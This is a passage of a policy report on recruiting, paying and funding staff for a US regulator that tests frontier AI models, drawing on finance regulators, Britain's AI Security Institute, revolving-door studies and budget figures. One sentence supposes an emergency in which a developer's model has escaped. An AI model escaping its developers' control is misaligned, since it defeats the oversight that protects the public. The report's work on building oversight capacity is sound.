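Job security is worth something too, but little compared with these differences. Suppose an engineer earning $500,000 a year has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing the job and would need six months to find another. The average loss is $25,000 a year, which closes less than a tenth of the gap. Federal jobs have also become less secure since the administration reclassified some career staff in June 2026, under the procedure set out in OPM's *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). An evaluator whose work influences policy could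 reasonably worry about being reclassified too.

### Why the gap exists

A company pays a researcher well because it keeps much of the value of the research. If a researcher finds a way to train models with 1% less computation, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computation saves $100 million. It could pay the researcher several million dollars and still keep most of the saving. Its rivals want the same saving, so they bid for the researcher too, and pay rises towards what the work is worth to them.

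Now suppose an evaluator's work reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. On average this is also worth $100 million, but the benefit is spread over about 340 million Americans, or roughly 30 cents each. People benefit whether or not they pay, and most will never know what the evaluator did. Economists call this a public good. The agency receives no income from reducing the risk, so its accounts show the evaluator only as a cost.

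Some highly paid researchers may create less value for society than for their employers, because part of what a company buys is an advantage over its rivals. If a researcher moves from one developer to another and the main effect is that customers switch too, the new employer gains much more than the public does. Society might therefore lose less than the researcher's salary suggests if the same person moved into government.

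Politics holds federal pay down, although the government could use tax revenue to pay evaluators more. A 1970 law was meant to keep federal pay comparable with private pay, but from 1978 presidents proposed, and Congress accepted, smaller raises than comparability required. By 1990 the average gap had reached 25%, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Recruitment, Retention, and Utilization of Federal Scientists and Engineers* (1993). Members of Congress have earned $174,000 since 2009, and it is awkward for them to vote to pay an official several times that.

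Federal pay rose by 1% in 2026, and in August Trump proposed no raise for most federal workers in 2027. *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers* (Wagner, 2026) reports his claim that a freeze would not hurt recruitment or retention. That may be true for jobs where federal pay is already competitive, but it is hard to believe for AI specialists.

The effects of low pay are hard to isolate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 20% of the Defense Department's technology workers between 1998 and 2021 had degrees from ranked universities, compared with more than 60% at the largest technology companies. The finding fits the view that the government loses many of the candidates whom companies want most, although a degree is a crude measure of ability. It doesn't prove that pay is the reason, because slow hiring or dull work could also have driven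 applicants away.

### What happened in finance

Finance offers the longest record of an industry whose pay outgrew pay elsewhere, including at its regulators. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef's *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012), which covers 1909 to 2006, found that finance jobs were highly paid, complex and dependent on skilled workers before about 1940 and again after 1985, but not in between.

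Pay in finance was lower in the decades after the banking laws of the 1930s, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks and limited the interest they could pay. High pay returned as governments removed such restrictions. Until 1990, people in finance earned about the same as people with similar education in other industries. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more than their counterparts elsewhere. Greater risk to earnings could explain about half of the rise in the average premium.

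In an earlier version of the study, from 2009, Philippon and Reshef also argued that regulators could not attract and keep highly skilled financial workers at government salaries, did not understand the industry well enough to supervise it, and failed partly for that reason before the financial crisis. They inferred this from the wage gap and did not test whether agencies with better-paid staff caught more problems.

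The inference is reasonable, but the crisis has other explanations. In 2000, Congress had kept many derivatives, the contracts that helped spread the losses, largely outside regulators' reach, and some senior officials believed that markets would discipline themselves. A brilliant examiner alone could not have overcome either problem. The main bank regulators had also been free to pay more than the General Schedule since 1989, and they still missed a great deal.

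Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the largest known, gives some support to both views. An outside analyst, Harry Markopolos, repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission that Madoff's returns were impossible. The agency's inspector general later found that inexperienced staff had handled the investigations badly, which suggests that expertise mattered. But Markopolos had already given the agency the crucial analysis for free, and it didn't act on it.

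For AI, the timing of the pay gap is more worrying than the study's exact numbers. The premium in finance took about sixteen years to grow from nothing to 50%, which gave Congress time to notice and adjust regulators' pay. A senior evaluator can already earn more than twice as much at an AI company as on the General Schedule, and there is no federal regulator for frontier models yet. Regulation is also unlikely to bring private pay down in AI. It seems to have done so in banking after the 1930s, where the laws made many jobs simpler, but a law requiring AI developers to test their models would make them compete harder for the evaluators the regulator needs.

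## Recruiting and keeping specialists on public pay

The federal government can't outbid AI companies for most evaluators, but it has more freedom over pay and hiring than the General Schedule alone would give it. Congress has repeatedly let agencies leave that scale when they needed scarce specialists. Britain has built a team of more than 100 technical staff on salaries that would fit under the US federal pay ceiling. Pay is therefore only part of the problem. Slow hiring, insecure jobs and poor access to models also drive people away, and some of these are cheaper to fix than pay.

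### Special pay authorities

Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay in 1989, in response to the collapse of hundreds of savings banks. By law, they must keep pay comparable across the agencies, partly so that they don't poach each other's examiners. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gained the power to set its own pay in 2002, after the Government Accountability Office found that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Fewer left after the SEC raised salaries, although the technology bust had also reduced outside job offers.

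The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an authority closer to what an AI regulator needs. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets it appoint outstanding scientists without the usual competition and pay them up to the president's salary, $400,000. The median engineer at an AI company would still earn more than an AI evaluator on $350,000, but 1.4 times as much rather than 2.3 times. High pay did not make the FDA a secure employer, as the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025.

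The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 already lets NIST, CAISI's parent agency, appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, which is $292,300 in 2026. Fifteen posts would cover the senior half of a small testing team, but CAISI has to compete for them with NIST's work on semiconductors and quantum computing. A law creating a regulator could set aside similar posts for it.

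Any agency can also ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) for critical pay, normally up to $253,100. The law allows only 800 such posts across the government, and the agency has to make a separate case for each, so critical pay may work for a chief scientist but not for a whole team.

Special pay can cause resentment when two people do similar work and one earns $90,000 more. The regulator can limit this by tying each salary to a published level of responsibility, as Britain does, instead of to the candidate's last offer from a company.

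### Faster hiring and temporary service

The Commerce Department hired quickly when it set up an office to distribute $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. It recruited more than 100 people in about a year, many of them from finance and industry. Direct-hire authority helped by letting the department make offers to qualified candidates without ranking all the applicants. The office also had its own money for staff and a commerce secretary who cared about recruitment. An AI regulator with direct-hire authority but without that funding or support would probably hire more slowly.

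A temporary post suits people who would never make a career in government. An evaluator who gives up $278,000 a year loses about $556,000 over a two-year post, which someone with valuable company shares may accept. The disadvantage for the agency is that people leave soon after they have learned the job.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, examines three ways to bring in outside experts. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a university or non-profit can lend an employee and share the cost, but a company can't, which excludes the frontier developers. An agency can hire people from companies as experts or consultants, but they may not do work that its regular employees already do. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring, allows a wider range of work but provides no way to share the cost. Bringing someone in by any of these routes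 routinely takes three to six months.

In December 2025, OPM added another scheme, the US Tech Force, which is meant to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years. It is aimed mainly at people early in their careers who will build government software, so it could supply an AI regulator with engineers but probably not research leads.

### Reserves, contractors and national laboratories

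The Institute for Law & AI also proposes a reserve corps of experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance, train together and call up in a crisis. Reservists would get similar pay and job protection to military reservists. The corps would be much cheaper than employing hundreds of specialists who are rarely all needed at once.

A reserve has two weaknesses in an AI emergency. A developer whose model has escaped will want its best engineers working on its own response. Reservists from that company also couldn't investigate it fairly, and those from its rivals would have an interest in the result. The reserve should therefore draw heavily on universities, non-profits and security firms that don't depend on frontier developers. Even then it can't replace permanent staff, because the regulator needs people who will notice the crisis and know whom to call.

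Contractors avoid most federal pay limits. The government may reimburse a contractor for more than $600,000 a year in pay for one employee, so a contractor's evaluator can legally earn more than twice as much public money as the official supervising the work. If the agency already has a contract, the contractor can start within days or weeks. But under federal rules, only officials can make decisions such as issuing an order. An agency that contracts out too much testing may also lose the ability to tell good work from bad. Many testing firms also want the AI developers as customers.

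The Energy Department's national laboratories are a better source of staff for classified work. Private organisations and universities run most of the laboratories, so most of their scientists are not paid on the General Schedule. The laboratories have cleared staff, secure computers and long experience with nuclear and biological dangers. Since 2024 the department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic to test whether models reveal dangerous nuclear information. The laboratories' scientists know less about frontier models than about weapons, so they would work best in mixed teams with AI evaluators.

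| Method | Legal basis | Pay limit | Usual speed | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulators' scales | Banking law of 1989 and later statutes | Each agency sets its own, above the General Schedule | Months | A large permanent staff |
| FDA scientific posts | 21st Century Cures Act | $400,000 | Weeks to months | A model for a new AI law |
| NIST critical experts | CHIPS and Science Act | $292,300, for 15 posts | Weeks to months | Research leads and senior evaluators |
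| Direct hire | OPM approval or a statute | The agency's normal scale | Weeks to months | Engineers and junior evaluators |
| IPA loan | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Home employer's salary, with shared costs | Three to six months | University scientists |
| Expert, consultant or Schedule A post | Federal personnel law and OPM rules | Normally near the General Schedule ceiling | Three to six months | Short projects |
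| Contractor or national laboratory | A contract or an agreement between agencies | Over $600,000 in reimbursable pay | Weeks if the agreement exists | Extra capacity and classified tests |

### Using AI to reduce the number of staff

A regulator can also use AI to do more with the staff it has. Much of an evaluation consists of running thousands of trials, reading transcripts and sorting failures, and AI tools can do much of this. Designing the test and deciding what a result means are harder to delegate to AI, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

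Suppose an evaluation takes 16 staff-weeks, half of which go on running tests and reading transcripts, and AI tools reduce that half by three-quarters. The evaluation then takes ten staff-weeks, or two and a half weeks for a team of four. With 26 releases a year, three teams and a four-week deadline, the share of models that pass untested falls from 21% to at most 10%. Hiring a fourth team would have about the same effect.

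These savings come with a new dependence on developers' models. If a regulator uses a developer's model to grade that developer's next one, the grader may miss faults the two models share or favour answers like its own. Staff should use models from at least two developers and check a random sample of transcripts themselves. The regulator also needs people experienced enough to notice when the tools stop working properly, so automation reduces the number of junior evaluators more than the number of senior ones.

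### Obstacles that pay does not explain

Slow hiring loses candidates and leaves posts empty for longer when staff leave. If staff in a team of 30 stay for three years on average and each replacement takes five months, nearly four posts will be empty at any time, the equivalent of a whole evaluation team. Cutting the replacement time to six weeks would reduce that to about one empty post.

Part of the delay comes from personnel offices that don't know how to judge technical candidates. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that agencies usually have no recruiters dedicated to technical hiring and lack money for skills tests. They also use a job classification system from the 1940s designed for clerical work. A 2024 law requires agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on self-ratings, but a test helps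 only if someone qualified writes and marks it. For a small regulator, one technical recruiter may be more useful than another evaluator.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Secret security clearance usually takes several months, and the highest levels can take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get one, which excludes many AI researchers working in America. Past drug use can also disqualify candidates or deter them from applying. The regulator can reduce these problems by keeping most of its tests unclassified and letting new staff work on those while they wait for clearance.

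Researchers also care about what they will work on. A company can offer them unreleased models and thousands of advanced chips. An evaluator who has to wait weeks for computing time, or who can use a model only through the same interface as an ordinary customer, will learn less each year and become less employable. Legal access to models and a guaranteed share of computing power therefore help a regulator recruit staff as well as test models.

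The dismissals of 2025 damaged the government's reputation as an employer. About a quarter of federal AI job listings had appeared since the start of 2024, so many recent recruits were still on probation, with little job protection, when the cuts began in February 2025 (Brookings, *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*). The federal workforce shrank by around 250,000. The administration closed 18F, a small team that built digital services, and nearly every member of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service resigned in April 2025. In July 2026 the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was also leaving, to return to the software company Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*).

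Whatever salary a new regulator offers, candidates will remember that the government can dismiss someone from a "permanent" job during the first year. A fixed-term contract with severance pay would be a more believable promise. For an engineer earning $250,000 a year, six months' severance would cost $125,000, and the agency would pay it only if it ended the contract early.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

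The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can recruit evaluators without matching company pay. Its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers and engineers, sets out five levels, each paid ordinary civil service pay plus a technical allowance.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
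| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At $1.33 to the pound, the top salary is about $193,000, slightly less than the General Schedule ceiling. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only, which at level 7 is about £21,600, or 15% of total salary. An undated earlier advertisement on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* page listed the same £145,000 maximum with a base of £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so someone on the maximum salary gains only about £1,700 in pension contributions.

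These salaries are low for someone leaving a frontier company but attractive to many academics. In August, the Alan Turing Institute (2026), a public research body in London, advertised posts for senior research associates at £57,000 to £58,482. UK AISI's lowest technical level starts above that, and its highest pays about two and a half times as much. UK AISI's *Director AISI* notice offered £100,000 to £162,500, which is not vastly more than its top researchers earn.

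The institute also had to persuade the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, to let it hire differently. British law normally requires fair and open competition, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows exceptions justified by the needs of the civil service. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute was competing in 2024 for people who expected to start work about a week after applying. The Commission devised and piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute fill certain kinds of post without asking permission each time, provided it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported what it had done. The Commission expanded the pilot as it gained confidence, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

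Congress could copy this arrangement. OPM would approve a class of evaluator jobs once, set the interview standards and audit the results, while the regulator made its own offers. Publishing the senior appointments, as Britain does, would help expose favouritism.

The UK AI Security Institute still tests candidates thoroughly, with one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical roles, according to its *Careers* page. It can sponsor visas for nearly all nationalities, so it can recruit from a much larger pool than an American agency that hires only citizens. Security clearance remains an obstacle, since the common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten.

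UK AISI says its more than 100 technical staff came from industry, universities and non-profits. Its early leaders included Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The first reason Irving gives in *Why I joined AISI* for taking a government job is that coordination is important and short of resources. The institute promises researchers early access to frontier models, ample computing power and freedom to publish.

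The institute's access to models is less secure than the recruitment notices suggest. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), but Britain has no legal power to prevent another interruption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

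There seems to be no published retention rate, so it is harder to establish how many people stay, but senior turnover has been high. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the founding members, left less than a year after the institute began. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, later replaced Oliver Ilott as director on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By late November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who are named on its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving has left as chief scientist, and Yarin Gal as research director.

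The AI Security Institute has continued its work through these changes, which suggests that it can replace people. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* praises its "deep bench" and says Irving will stay on as an adviser, an inexpensive way to keep some of a leader's knowledge. In October the institute had only eight listings on its jobs page, and several were general invitations to get in touch. But one was for a research director, the kind of post companies compete hardest to fill.

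In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former risk adviser at the institute, also says that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that well-meant practices such as hiding candidates' names can make it harder to recognise rare expertise. In a field where a few hundred people have done the relevant work, a candidate's publications may be the best evidence of ability, but recruiters can't review them without seeing the candidate's name.

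### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than UK AISI but less freedom to recruit. It hires under the European Commission's staff rules, and its staff are a mix of permanent officials, temporary and contract staff, and experts on loan from national governments. Applicants normally have to be EU citizens. Many technology specialists join as contract agents, whose basic pay starts at somewhat over €4,000 a month and who can usually stay for no more than six years. Low taxes and an allowance for people who move to Brussels raise take-home pay, but the office can't simply add a technical allowance of £70,000.

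The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that included people who write policy, fund research and promote the use of AI. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing AI agents requires deep expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide. The Commission's power to appoint outside testers helps with shortages, but someone inside the office still has to choose the testers and defend their findings against a developer's lawyers. The United States would do better to combine the Commission's legal powers with British hiring rules than to choose one of the two models.

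### Evidence on the revolving door

A regulator that recruits from developers and loses people to them will face accusations of capture. AI companies have hired former officials, and *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) follows moves between the Biden administration and the industry. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as army secretary, and *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a business professor's concern about conflicts of interest. These cases don't show whether the prospect of moving made anyone more lenient in office, which is what matters for a regulator.

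An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may pass a doubtful model, or write a softer report, to avoid offending a future employer. But a company may also want to hire an evaluator who found a flaw its own staff missed, which gives someone hoping for such an offer a reason to be strict.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested these possibilities in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough each case was by the damages collected as a share of investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than the others, though there was some evidence that those based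 in Washington had been more lenient.

This is encouraging, but abler lawyers may win tougher penalties and get better job offers even if the offers don't affect their effort. The employers were also mostly law firms, which profit when clients fear the SEC, whereas a frontier developer gains nothing from a strict regulator.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied the online CVs of about 35,000 people who had worked in bank regulation. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that banks were buying knowledge of complicated rules. If banks had been rewarding leniency, more should have left when enforcement was weak. During periods of intense enforcement, even more people joined the agencies than left. The agencies lost more people when the industry was booming,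 and stays had become shorter over time, especially for the better educated. Both findings suggest that an AI agency recruiting during a boom would struggle to keep its specialists.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that measures of financial firms' risk tended to fall after the firms hired former regulators. That would be surprising if firms hired these people mainly to get away with taking more risk, though a firm may also hire a former regulator because it has already decided to become more careful.

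The best evidence that officials favor future employers comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other likely employers. Patent examiners make many decisions largely alone, and few outsiders check each one, whereas an SEC lawyer works on a public case in which a good result can make a reputation.

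An AI evaluator could resemble either the patent examiner or the SEC lawyer. An evaluator who decides alone and in private whether a safeguard is "good enough" is in the patent examiner's position. A team whose methods and findings will be published within 60 days is closer to the SEC lawyer's, because other employers can see good work. The small number of developers increases the danger in the first case, since each is a likely employer. It may reduce the danger in the second, because finding a serious fault may impress all of a developer's rivals, while leniency impresses at most that developer.

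There is little direct evidence about AI officials yet. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a 2026 study of 27 former federal chief AI officers, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. That counts slightly against the idea that people use such posts to break into the industry. But chief AI officers manage their own agency's use of AI and don't decide whether a developer can release a model, so the study provides little evidence about leniency.

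### Conflict rules and what they cost

Federal law already has three main safeguards against conflicts of interest. Recusal keeps officials away from matters in which they have a personal stake, disposing of shares removes the stake, and cooling-off rules limit what officials may do after leaving. Each safeguard makes recruitment harder, so a small agency should aim them at the most serious conflicts.

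Officials can commit a crime by knowingly taking part in a matter that affects their own finances, including a decision about a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules also normally bar new staff from matters involving a former employer for a year. In an agency that oversees about five developers, recusal from one can remove a fifth of a person's work, often the part they know best. To reduce this loss, the agency should put evaluators from the same developer on the same team, so that the other teams can test that developer's models without them.

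Shares are a bigger problem because developers give staff much of their pay in shares. An official may be unable to sell them until the developer lists on the stock market, which leaves recusal as the only option. Permanent officials who have to sell can often get a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or broad funds. For someone with $2 million of shares that cost almost nothing, this postpones a federal tax bill of about $476,000. Temporary advisers classed as special government employees don't qualify, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that few people want to sell their holdings for a few months' service. Congress could extend the certificates to these advisers.

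Federal cooling-off rules mostly restrict former officials from lobbying the government, and don't stop them from taking a job. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule. For a year after leaving, they can't work for a bank they were assigned to. This is a good model for an AI regulator because it applies only where the temptation is greatest.

A ban on joining any frontier developer would cost staff much more. An evaluator who earns $222,200 a year for three years and then has to spend a year in a $250,000 job instead of a $500,000 one loses $250,000, equivalent to a pay cut of about $83,000 for each year in government. Many candidates would weigh that loss before accepting. If Congress wants the wider ban, it should pay people during the waiting period.

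Britain is moving towards selective rules on former officials' jobs. Its government abolished the committee that had advised on them, and in October 2025 it gave the Civil Service Commission a new duty to advise on moves by the most senior civil servants and political advisers, as the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2026) describes. Ministers wanted most applications to go through quickly so that officials could concentrate on the few serious cases, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. On 17 November 2026 the Commission published its recommendations for modernising the rules. An AI regulator has a special reason to look at moves below the top ranks, because a mid-level evaluator may have more influence over a test result than the director.

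### Hiring the first 30 people

The plan below assumes that the regulator begins inside the Commerce Department, can use ten of NIST's 15 critical-expert posts and has direct-hire authority for the rest of its technical staff. The salaries for particular jobs are suggestions within the legal limits.

| Job | Number | Where to look | Route and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | Research management, in or out of government | Senior executive post, up to $228,000 |
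| Leads for cyber, biology, loss of control and measurement | 4 | Developers, non-profits and universities | Critical-expert posts, up to $292,300 |
| Senior evaluators | 6 | CAISI, developers and independent testing groups | Critical-expert posts, $230,000–$280,000 |
| Evaluators | 6 | New PhDs and security testers | Direct hire, $130,000–$197,200 |
| Engineers for computing and test tools | 5 | Technology firms and technologists who left government in 2025 | Direct hire, $130,000–$197,200 |
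| Specialists in biology and weapons | 3 | National laboratories and universities | Loans, at their home salaries |
| Incident investigators | 2 | Federal cyber agencies | Loans from those agencies |
| Lawyer and policy officer | 2 | The FDA, the SEC and similar regulators | Normal federal scale |
| Technical recruiter | 1 | A technology firm or research organisation | Normal federal scale |

The 12 evaluators make three teams of four, each with two senior members. When all three teams are busy, the four leads can form a fourth. With 26 releases a year, the fourth team would reduce the share of models that go untested from 21% to about 10%. The five unused critical-expert posts would go to NIST's other programmes, or to the regulator if it had to replace a lead quickly.

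The recruiter and the director should start first, along with the five specialists and investigators on loan if their employers agree in advance. The director should then hire the leads, because good evaluators will want to know who they'd work for. A realistic target is 12 people after four months, 20 after eight and all 30 after a year. New staff can begin on unclassified tests while they wait for clearances. Contractors can run test software in the meantime, but a federal employee should write every finding.

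Three-year contracts with an option to renew would give most people time to learn the job and use what they've learned. The agency should stagger the end dates so that no more than about ten people leave in one year, and start looking for a replacement six months before each contract ends. It should also let evaluators publish methods that don't help attackers, give them guaranteed computing time, and promote excellent researchers who don't want to manage anyone.

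The director should report hiring times, refusals and departures to Congress every quarter. If the average time from application to offer exceeds eight weeks, the agency will start losing good candidates to faster employers. If more than a third of first-choice candidates refuse, the recruiter should find out why before anyone asks for more money, because the reason may be clearances or having to sell shares. The loss of two leads in a year, or of more than a quarter of the evaluators within 18 months, suggests a problem with management or political pressure as well as pay.

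Other signs appear in the work itself. Evaluators may spend more time waiting for models or computers than testing, or they may report a developer's figures without reproducing any of them. Contractors may be the only people who can explain how a test works. The director should also watch where staff come from and go to. If more than half of the evaluators have worked for the same developer, recusals could leave nobody experienced enough to test its models. If evaluators who leave for a developer consistently gave it better marks than their colleagues did, someone outside the agency should re-run their tests.

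## Setting the budget and choosing who pays it

A team of 30 on those salaries would cost about $14 million a year, counting benefits, offices, contracts and computing. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. So even a small regulator would need more money than CAISI has had, and whoever provides the money may gain influence over its work.

### What a testing centre costs

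The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published the fullest costing of CAISI. It found that CAISI had about $15 million available in fiscal 2026. Congress supplied $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also costed two larger versions. A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of American and foreign models and write baseline standards. A fully equipped one, at $84 million, could carry out every task assigned to CAISI in the administration's AI Action Plan.

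IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the General Schedule ceiling in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and administration. The ratio comes from NIST's accounts. Each post then costs about $351,000. The numbers of posts below come from dividing each of IFP's four task budgets by that cost, which gives roughly how many people each budget would pay for.

| Task | IFP's budget | Posts implied |
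|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP then adds one support post for every six to ten technical ones, and 10% for other overheads. It adds a further 10% of that sum for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. With one support post for every ten technical ones, staff costs rise to $57 million, overheads bring the total to $63 million, and contracts, grants and computing bring it to $74 million. With one for every six, the total is $79 million. IFP's figure of $84 million is a little higher, perhaps because IFP counts leaders and briefing staff separately. Working backwards, $84 million would pay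 for about 184 people and $26 million for about 57.

The salary assumption is still good. The ceiling has since risen by only $2,000, and updating the salary would add less than $1 million.

A more doubtful assumption is that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free their developers for other work. At METR's rate, models' time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so officials may soon learn very little from a test designed around a day's work. It would be safer to treat the 70 development posts as permanent.

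IFP also costed a centre that tests and advises, but a regulator would need lawyers, investigators and people on call for emergencies. Forty more posts at the same cost per post would add about $14 million and bring the total close to $100 million. A regulator that oversees five developers could save some of this money by leaving international standards to NIST.

### The price of higher salaries

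Matching company pay for all staff would be expensive, but applying IFP's multiplier would overstate the cost, because a better-paid evaluator doesn't need a bigger office or more computers. The table shows what higher salaries would add to the $84 million budget, for all 148 posts or for the most senior quarter. It includes an assumed 25% on top of each raise for pension contributions and payroll taxes.

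| Salary | Extra for all 148 posts | New total | Extra for 37 senior posts | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $10 million | $94 million | $3 million | $87 million |
| $292,300 | $18 million | $102 million | $4 million | $88 million |
| $350,000 | $29 million | $113 million | $7 million | $91 million |
| $500,000 | $56 million | $140 million | $14 million | $98 million |

The last row roughly matches the median total pay of a software engineer at an AI company. At that level of pay, the whole centre would cost $140 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic has recently spent on its employees in a week.

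Raising the pay of 37 senior people to $350,000 would cost as much as hiring 20 more people at the ordinary rate. An agency that can't fill its senior posts should probably choose the raises, since extra junior staff can't replace someone who knows how to design a test, but one with plenty of good senior applicants should choose the extra posts. Either way, the agency needs legal authority to pay the salaries, and NIST can pay $292,300 to only 15 people.

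Computing is a smaller expense. Khan argues in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint that the main costs are scarce experts and classified computing facilities, because running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. IFP's 8% for computing comes to about $5.7 million a year, which may be too little because a model that works on a test for a whole day uses far more computing than one that answers a question.

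### What Congress has provided

Trump signed the 2026 spending law for the Commerce Department on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Federal Budget IQ reports that the accompanying statement reserved at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and up to $10 million for CAISI. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

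| Yearly amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's 2026 appropriation |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre |
| $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped centre |
| About $88 million | Britain's AI Security Institute, at £66 million |
| About $100 million | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 |

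The White House requested $11 million to keep CAISI running and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed the government.

Obernolte's bill would authorise less than the White House has requested, and an authorisation only permits later spending. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte said at a July hearing that CAISI would need closer to $100 million a year. He had already proposed that figure in an amendment, then withdrawn it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI needed more money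 to recruit people for temporary service.

Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. A House committee approved its spending bill 32 to 28 in May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding local projects. House Appropriations Democrats calculate that this is $119 million less than in 2026. Under the bill, any increase for CAISI would have to come from this smaller account. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on a draft on 12 November.

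A stopgap law extends current spending until 11 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. At its 2026 rate, CAISI would receive about $2 million for the ten weeks from 1 October, instead of about $5 million under the White House request. Negotiations over the full-year bills continue, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

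IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure depends on what counts as the budget, and is nearer $350 million if one uses total British public spending of about £1.3 trillion and US federal spending of about $7 trillion. Comparing cash amounts is more useful, because CAISI and its British counterpart test many of the same models. Britain spends nearly nine times as much as Congress gives CAISI.

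### Relying on yearly appropriations

When Congress funds the regulator, developers can't threaten to cut off its income, and elected members have to justify the cost. But a few members of an appropriations committee can cut the budget without changing the law, and a late budget makes it risky to offer anyone a three-year contract.

Congress can reduce the second problem by providing money that remains available for more than one year. The Senate draft for 2027, for example, gives the Commerce Department's trade promotion agency $590 million, of which $102 million would remain available until September 2028. Congress could provide an AI regulator's whole salary budget on those terms.

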